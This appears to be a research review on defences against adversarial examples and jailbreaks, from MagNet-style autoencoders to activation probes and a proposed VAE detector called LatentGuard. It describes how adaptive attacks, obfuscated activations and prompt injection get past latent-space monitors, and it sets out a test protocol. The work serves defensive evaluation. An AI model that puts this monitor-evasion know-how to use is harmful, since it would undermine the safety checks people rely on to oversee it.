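This protection works only if the attacker prepares for a single autoencoder. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained their own copies of the defence and built images that fooled all of them. These images also fooled the defender's version, which used different autoencoders. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average Euclidean distortion was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an unprotected classifier.

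An attacker did not need to know about MagNet to get past it. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked the unprotected classifier with a method that limits both the Euclidean distance and the sum of the changes, which concentrates the changes on fewer pixels. Meng and Chen had tested three distance measures, but not this sum. About 90% of the resulting images on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 got past MagNet, compared with 10% and 52% for an older attack that used only Euclidean distance.

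Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet but could not make it as strong as Meng and Chen's original, so these attack success rates may be too high for the original. Meng suggested ways to strengthen the defence, but the attack still beat the improved versions 56% to 94% of the time on MNIST.

### VAEs that clean images

*PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) used a VAE whose encoder and decoder receive a class label along with the image. To clean a picture of a digit, PuVAE rebuilds it ten times, once as each digit from 0 to 9, and gives the classifier the version closest to the input. An altered 7 should still look most like the version rebuilt as a 7. The training loss favours typical members of each class over faithful copies, so that the decoder does not reproduce the attacker's changes.

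When the VAE cleaned attacked images, the classifiers were 81% to 93% accurate on MNIST but only 32% to 36% accurate on CIFAR-10. Without the VAE, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were at least 80% accurate on unaltered images. Photographs of one class vary far more than drawings of one digit, so rebuilding them as typical examples may destroy details that the classifier needs. The published tables do not include accuracy on unaltered images after cleaning, so we cannot tell how much of the loss the VAE itself caused.

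Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, trained a VAE to reconstruct the clean original from an attacked image. They made twelve attacked versions of every training image, using three attack methods with four settings each. Accuracy under attack averaged 94.9% on MNIST and 44.3% on CIFAR-10. Further training the VAE and classifier together raised these averages to 97.6% and 50.4%.

Defense-VAE needs examples of attacks for training, unlike MagNet and PuVAE. Using Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Li and Ji left out one attack method at a time during training, then tested the defence against it. Accuracy changed little when they left out either of two closely related methods, but leaving out the third, a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, cut accuracy against it from 74–87% to 31–44%. Adding a similar attack to the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy. LatentGuard could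 have a similar weakness that its tests on familiar jailbreaks would not reveal.

In Li and Ji's main attacks, which they call "white-box", the attacker had full access only to the classifier. Neither they nor Hwang and colleagues report an attack on the VAE and the classifier together. That kind of attack had reduced MagNet's accuracy to almost zero.

### Rejecting an image by its code

The closest forerunner of refusing a prompt by its code is a classifier from Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*. In place of the usual single bell curve, their prior is a mixture of narrow ones, one for each class. For MNIST, the code has ten entries, and the curve for each digit is centred where one entry is 1 and the others are 0. The training loss for an image x is

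loss = ‖x − decoder(code + noise)‖² + α × ‖code − centre of the correct class‖²

where α sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and tight classes. The classifier labels an image by the nearest centre. It rejects the image if the code is too far from that centre, or if the reconstruction error is too high. On MNIST, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.018, while any two centres are 1.41 apart, or about 77 standard deviations. Almost all of the code space therefore belongs to no class, and the system rejects any image whose code falls there.

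The two checks are meant to be hard to pass together. To get an image of a 2 classified as a 6, the attacker has to move its code close to the centre for 6. The decoder then produces a 6, but the attacker's image must still look like a 2, so the reconstruction error is high.

The system correctly labelled 98.0% of unaltered MNIST images, rejected 1.8% and mislabelled 0.2%. It mislabelled 4.6% of photographs of house numbers. Ghosh and colleagues also attacked the system using full knowledge of its encoder, decoder and both thresholds. They took 1,000 images from each data set and altered them to try to make the system label each image as each of the nine other digits. The system rejected or correctly labelled every altered image.

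This was a much harder test than MagNet's main one. But the designers ran it themselves, using one search method that had to balance the code, the reconstruction error and the size of the change. The search found no successful images, which is weaker evidence for the defence than if independent attackers had tried several approaches and failed.

### Evaluations that had looked strong

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that an attack can fail even when the defence is weak. They studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that had been presented as able to resist attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them disrupted the gradients that standard attacks follow, for example by adding randomness or steps with no useful gradient. This stopped the attacks from finding misclassified images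 that existed close to the originals. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then estimated the gradients in other ways and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

Like MagNet, two of the seven defences tried to move images back towards ordinary ones. PixelDefend changes an image to make it more probable under a generative model. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the new attack reduced this to 9%. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. The attack on Defense-GAN was only partly successful, working 45% of the time.

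Athalye and colleagues also describe signs that an attack is not working properly. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Allowing more distortion should raise the success rate, and an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed. If the results break any of these rules, a low success rate probably reflects a poor attack, and the tester should improve the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

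By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attackers, up from almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had such tests. Its attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single attack would have worked on every defence.

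One of the thirteen defences resembled Ghosh and colleagues' system: a VAE-based classifier that also rejected images with unusual output probabilities. For CIFAR-10, its VAE received features from an ordinary pretrained network instead of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues found altered images whose features resembled those of an image from another class. The VAE could not tell the two apart, and the attack succeeded every time. A VAE that takes a language model's activations as input depends on another network in the same way. If a harmful prompt produced the activations of a harmless one, the VAE would give it the harmless prompt's code.

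The same classifier also misclassified an unaltered MNIST image 5% to 10% of the time because it drew its codes at random. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. A detector that uses the encoder's mean instead of a random code does not have this weakness.

### Why the defences failed

Designers of detectors in this period assumed that adversarial examples differ from natural images in some way the attacker cannot avoid. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* compared ten detection methods and concluded that the supposed differences came from the particular attacks the designers had tested and were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Some of the methods failed even against attackers who did not know about them.

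An autoencoder is also a neural network, so an attacker can mislead it as well as the classifier it protects. Carlini and Wagner measured this on APE-GAN, a similar defence that uses a generative network to clean images. Their attacked images were 4.3 units from the originals on average, and cleaning increased that distance to 5.8 units.

Low reconstruction error also does not prove that an input is natural. Suppose every ordinary image is a point (a, 0) with a between −1 and 1, and an autoencoder keeps the first coordinate as its code and sets the second to 0. It rebuilds the point (50, 0) perfectly, although that point is far from every ordinary image. Ghosh and colleagues also check the code, which would catch this point because 50 is far outside the usual range.

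Neither check helps if the classifier is wrong about an ordinary point like (0.3, 0). Athalye and colleagues found this kind of error in Defense-GAN. Its generative network can produce some images that are very close to a real digit but get the wrong label. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged. The practical attack worked only 45% of the time because Defense-GAN's search for the closest image is imperfect and sometimes alters the attacker's image.

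### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images and labelling them correctly are closely linked tasks. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject its input. It is robust at distance ε for an image if it labels that image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε.

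Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. The image found is at most ε/2 from the altered image, so by the triangle inequality it is at most ε from the original. The detector never accepts an image with the wrong label within that distance, so the image found has the right label. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

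The search would take far too long for the theorem to give a usable classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr points to evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim about detection at distance ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about classification at ε/2.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had an ordinary error rate of 5%. Against adaptive attacks at distance 4, it missed at most 19% of altered images while rejecting up to 20% of unaltered ones. These add up to a total error of at most 44%, so the detector was supposedly robust on at least 56% of images. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at distance 2, compared with 10%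 for the best known classifier.

One of these detectors could have been a breakthrough, so the theorem does not prove that they were weak. But most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors. The comparison also needs error rates at a chosen threshold, so a paper that reports only an AUROC does not give enough information for it.

### What carries over to text

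The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of words an attacker changes. If a detector is robust to ten changed words, there is a classifier that is robust to five. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. A persuasive rewording can replace every word and keep the harmful goal, while changing just "bread" to "bomb" can turn a request the model should answer into one it should refuse.

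A distance based on meaning would be more useful, but there is no agreed one, and some common candidates break the triangle inequality, which the proof needs. One is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two text embeddings. For three embeddings at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1 apart, more than 0.29 + 0.29. The theorem is therefore only a rough warning for text. A claim to detect every disguised version of a request is very strong, but nobody can work out exactly which classifier it would imply.

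Jailbreakers also have more freedom than attackers of image classifiers. Ghosh and colleagues' defence depends on the attacker needing to preserve the original picture. Someone writing a jailbreak has no original text to preserve and can choose any wording that gets a useful answer, so a jailbreak could have both a code close to those of benign prompts and a low reconstruction error. The attacker's main constraint is that the language model must still understand the request, which may leave a trace in the activations.

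Gradient-based attacks are harder on text than on images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap a token for another token, so they cannot follow gradients smoothly from one prompt to the next. This resembles the disrupted gradients that Athalye and colleagues studied. It slows gradient-based search, but successful prompts may still be common, and an attacker can also try rewordings without using gradients.

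The lessons about testing apply most directly to language models, because they do not depend on pixels or distances. Tests should use attackers who know how the defence works and attack the whole system, including the VAE. These attackers should design their attack after the defence is final, since an attack made for an earlier system may miss the new one's weak points. LatentGuard's published tests cover only oblivious attackers, so its results are comparable to MagNet's first results, not to MagNet's results under later attacks.

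## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Shu and colleagues tested LatentGuard only against attackers who were unaware of it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads each reply and revises the next prompt can learn where a defence is weak.

Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares fixed jailbreak templates with an attacker optimised by reinforcement learning. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the templates succeeded on 12% of harmful requests and the adaptive attacker on 94%. Testing only with fixed templates can also hide differences between defences. On Gemma-4-E4B, the templates succeeded 11% and 14% of the time against two methods of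 safety training, while the adaptive attacker succeeded 33% and 57% of the time, respectively.

### Four ways to fail

An attack can defeat a defence that sorts prompts and then edits activations in four ways:

- The attacker presents a harmful request so that it reads as benign.
- The activations look benign to the VAE, but the model still gives a harmful answer.
- The gate picks the wrong mode.
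- The gate picks the right mode, but later layers override the edit.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures the first failure. The researchers had a language model rewrite requests for help with cyberattacks as narratives, and an automatic judge checked that the answers were still harmful. Their selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, but only 2.4% of requests altered with published jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 21% of the rewritten requests, so the harmful intent was often still detectable in the text. The rewriting was not designed to defeat the probe, although the test set is called "adaptive red teaming", so an attacker who knew the probe could probably do better.

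The second failure is a problem for every defence that reads activations. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues tested several types of monitor, including VAEs scored by the ELBO, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) and found them vulnerable to attack. The attacks often cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%.

Compression makes this kind of failure possible in a VAE. LatentGuard compresses an activation of 4,096 numbers into a code of 2,052, so around any activation there are at least 2,044 independent directions in which a tiny change has almost no effect on the average code. A detector that uses only the 52 labelled entries is almost unaffected by tiny changes in at least 4,044 directions, and the language model's later layers may respond to some of them. Reconstruction error may reveal some of these changes. An attacker who works through text also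 cannot move activations freely, which makes these directions harder to exploit.

The rule that combines a gate's signals can cause the third failure. JBShield, a defence that reads activations, measures one signal for toxic content and another for jailbreaking. It flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds, so an attacker has to hide only one. Derya and Sunar (2026) found in *Revisiting JBShield* that their attack prompts triggered the jailbreak signal every time but almost never the toxicity signal. In LatentGuard, the same kind of mistake could do more damage, because the gate would send the attack to the answer mode.

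JBShield can also shift activations towards refusal instead of blocking the prompt. Up to 30.7% of the attacks still succeeded against this edit. According to Derya and Sunar, each signal controls its own part of the edit. If so, the toxicity signal was too low to activate its part, and the other part was active but often not enough to prevent a harmful answer. This would combine the third and fourth failures.

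A clearer case of the fourth comes from defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested AGRI, a defence that supplies the opening of the model's reasoning when a probe detects such an instruction. The probe often detected the instruction and the opening was in place, but the model still followed the instruction. An adaptive attacker succeeded 14% of the time on one model and 41% on another. AGRI adds text instead of editing activations, but a model could also disregard an edited code.

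For the whole system, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer is

(1 − R) × a + R × b

where R is again the gate's recall, a is the share of missed attacks that get a harmful answer, and b is the share of flagged attacks that get one despite the edit. Suppose that R is 70%, a is 80% and b is 10%. The attacker then succeeds 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of the time. A perfect edit would reduce this only to 24%, but raising the gate's recall to 90% would reduce it to 17%.

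### A detector that compares several layers

JBShield's designers reported a 0% success rate for an attack that took their detector into account. Derya and Sunar found no public code or detailed description for that attack. Their first attempts on Llama-3-8B, which ignored the detector, succeeded only 1% to 6% of the time. After they redesigned the attack around JBShield, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five set-ups. Changing the amount of data used to calibrate JBShield did not stop the attack, which still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time.

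These rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. Counting those as failed attacks lowers the average to about 43%. A tester who stopped after the first attempts would have concluded that JBShield was robust.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification. It works in four steps:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers, for each of the prompt's last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint.
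2. It calculates the average and covariance of the fingerprints of 100 harmless prompts, and does the same for 100 plainly harmful ones.
3. It measures a new prompt's Mahalanobis distance from each group and takes the smaller distance as the score.
4. It flags the prompt if the score is higher than 95% of those in the calibration data.

For example, a prompt at a distance of 9 from the harmless group and 2 from the harmful group scores 2. The median score was 2.7 for ordinary prompts of both kinds and 7.1 for the attacks on JBShield, so this prompt would pass. The detector flags prompts that resemble neither group and leaves plainly harmful requests to the model's own safety training.

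The new detector caught all 164 of those attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at a rate of 1%. Derya and Sunar then attacked it with full knowledge of its design, calibration data and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Much of that increase came from failed searches that ran to the step limit. Successful searches needed only about 4.6 times as many steps.

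The detector may hold up better because the attacker's two goals conflict. Derya and Sunar argue that stopping a refusal moves activations away from the pattern that harmless prompts produce, while avoiding detection requires matching it. Controlling one layer also gives little control over later ones, because each layer transforms the activations non-linearly. In the attacks on JBShield, activations were between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but had drifted back towards the harmful group by layer 32, which a detector that reads only layer 18 would miss.

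The 7% figure is open to serious doubt. In the published formula for the attack, the term meant to avoid detection appears to have the wrong sign, so it would make prompts easier to detect. This may be only a misprint, but if the code has the same error, the test used a flawed attack and the detector may be much weaker than it seems.

Even without this problem, 7% would not be an upper limit for all attackers. The attack added optimised text to each request, and the detector was worse at catching fluent prompts. It flagged 58% of jailbreaks from PAIR, which rewords requests, and 72% of those from AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreaks. JBShield caught 77% and 97%, but it was given 30 examples of each attack type and the type to expect. All the tests used the same language model.

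A VAE that reads a single layer shares one of JBShield's weaknesses. A defender could train VAEs at several layers and check whether the combination of their codes is normal, but that defence would need its own adaptive test.

### When an attack fails

In reporting on CounterSteer, a defence against indirect prompt injection, Russinovich is unusually careful about whether a failed attack was simply a poor one.

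CounterSteer finds a direction in activation space by comparing pairs of examples that differ only in whether the model follows a planted instruction. It then subtracts a fixed amount of that direction from every token's activations in retrieved material. It has no gate, so an attacker cannot trick it into switching off. It can edit only the retrieved material because the agent's software knows which tokens came from outside. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user writes the whole prompt, so there is no separate part to edit.

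On AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, the defence reduced successful attacks from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five models. The models kept 93–100% of their performance on harmless tasks. In a test on GPT-OSS-20B, none of 2,052 replayed attacks worked, compared with 128 without the defence. People had written these attacks to beat other systems, so they represent an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Attackers who adapted their attacks to the defence still succeeded 17.5% of the time on the same model, down from 67.3% without it.

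Russinovich also gave an attacker full access to the defence. Of 52 attempts to make the agent take an unauthorised action, 2 succeeded (95% confidence interval 1% to 13%). The attacker succeeded once in changing a detail of an action the user had requested, and the same planted text had worked without optimisation.

The paper describes the attacks' poor results as "a limit of the attack construction, not a robustness certificate". Russinovich had planned to check whether the first attack followed the same route as real compromises, and none of the 306 observed compromises had used its route. A second attack followed the right route, but 51 of its 52 searches stalled.

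This caution was justified, because a much weaker attacker changed details in 13 of 18 cases by sending up to 24 variants of each attack and observing the results. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued for image classifiers. The scoring explains part of the difference, since the attacker's exact text got through in only 1 of the 18 cases.

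In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for their defence, SENTINEL. While the model writes its answer, SENTINEL looks for parts of the prompt and answer that match in meaning, which should reveal what the user really wants. It scores those parts with the refusal direction and stops the answer if the score is too high.

The SENTINEL paper tests adaptive attacks on one model, Vicuna-7B, and concludes that the defence "remains resistant". The table compares attack success rates for three methods, with ranges covering two versions of each adaptive attack. GCG adds an optimised suffix to the prompt, and GPT-Fuzz repeatedly modifies jailbreak templates.

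| Attack | No defence | SENTINEL, ordinary attack | SENTINEL, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 81.7% | 6.0% | 3.0–4.3% |
| AutoDAN | 84.7% | 2.7% | 5.3–6.7% |
| GPT-Fuzz | 39.7% | 4.3% | 3.7–4.7% |

The adaptive version of GCG did worse than the ordinary one, although its designers knew more about the defence, which suggests that the adaptive attack was poor. It targeted only the step that extracts the user's intent, and one version often produced nonsense or off-topic answers. In their main account of the test, Chen and colleagues do not state the attacker's budget or show whether the searches had converged.

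SENTINEL may still be a useful defence, since it performed well against seven fixed attacks on four models. However, the models refused 21% to 34% of harmless requests that sound dangerous when using it, compared with 2% to 16% without it. The adaptive test shows only that these particular attacks failed on this model, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Chen and colleagues draw.

### Probes in layered systems

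AI companies already use activation probes as the first stage of a larger defence, where a false alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal.

In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout a conversation, including while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a second language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The system targets requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

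In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second model for a closer check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests for refusal. The researchers also paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
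|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly saves compute, using about one-fortieth as much as a single classifier for the whole exchange, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, above the oldest design's measured rate of 0.019. The designs also protected different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and questions between some tests.

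No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final design, where "universal" means that the jailbreak got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The paid attackers had also failed to find one for the two-classifier design, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A low discovery rate among one group of attackers may therefore not apply to a more skilled group.

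The probe and the external classifier made different mistakes more often than two external classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them worked well. A VAE might also add a different signal, but it would have to compete with a probe that needs very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. An encoder with a single matrix would need about 17 million to calculate LatentGuard's average code. That is still only about 0.1% of the computation needed to run an 8-billion-parameter language model, so the VAE's accuracy probably matters more than the compute it uses.

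Google has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The study behind them covered only inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
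| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Narrative rewrites | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe uses less than one ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model, and the two have different strengths. In a combined system, the probe handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. Sending it 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. The researchers state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

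### A test protocol

Tests of a VAE defence should report separate results for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence and for adaptive attackers with query, partial and full access. Full access should include the gate's threshold and the edit settings. If attacks succeed less often as access increases, the attack that uses more access needs improvement. Each defence also needs an attack designed for it. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) attacks four detectors in different ways and reports the most successful attack on each. Someone other than the designers should also attack the defence, since MagNet's best results did not hold up under outside testing.

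The defender should set the gate's threshold before the attacks begin, at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, and use the same threshold against every attack. The harmless prompts used to measure that rate should include ordinary traffic, requests with alarming words and harmless requests in jailbreak formats. The evaluation should report the rate for each type separately, because a low average could hide a group of users whose requests the system often refuses.

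**New attack families.** The attack families held out when testing the linear probe should also be held out when training the VAE, calibrating the gate, and choosing the layer and edit strength. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Probes for harmful replies reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they were trained on the same kind of conversation as the test, but only 0.75 when they were trained on real conversations of one kind and tested on other kinds.

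The defender should also use the final test set only once. Russinovich had an alternative version of CounterSteer that did better in every comparison during development but worse on the final test. Without a separate test set, the worse version would have looked like an improvement.

An evaluation should report the attacker's budget (attempts per request, compute used and any hours of human work) and how the attack success rate changes as that budget grows. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluation should allow a larger one.

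The success rate of a single attempt does not reliably predict the result of many. In the CounterSteer test that let an attacker try 24 variants, attempts succeeded about 30% of the time on average. If the attempts had been independent, a case would have had about a 0.02% chance (0.7²⁴) of resisting all 24, but 5 of the 18 cases did. Some cases were much harder to attack than others, so the tester has to make the repeated attempts.

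The number of different requests matters as well. Showing that the true success rate is below 1% takes about 300 requests without a success.

The tester should run the gate, VAE, edit and language model together, along with any other filters the service uses, and count how often the final answer gives harmful help. For each successful attack, the tester should also record which of the four failures occurred, because improving the edit won't stop an attack that the gate missed.

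The quality of the harmful answer matters because some attacks make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two methods of hiding a request reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one method and 49% with the other. An answer that gets past the defence may therefore be less useful to the attacker than the model's normal answers.

A defence should not get credit for stopping attacks by making the model useless. Russinovich rejects settings that prevent an agent from acting on legitimate tasks, even if they stop every attack.

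The tester should give the same attackers the same budget against a linear probe that triggers a stock refusal. The tester should set the probe to the same false positive rate as the VAE defence and redesign the attack to target the probe. If the probe system gives no more harmful answers than the VAE defence, the VAE has not made the model safer than the probe does.
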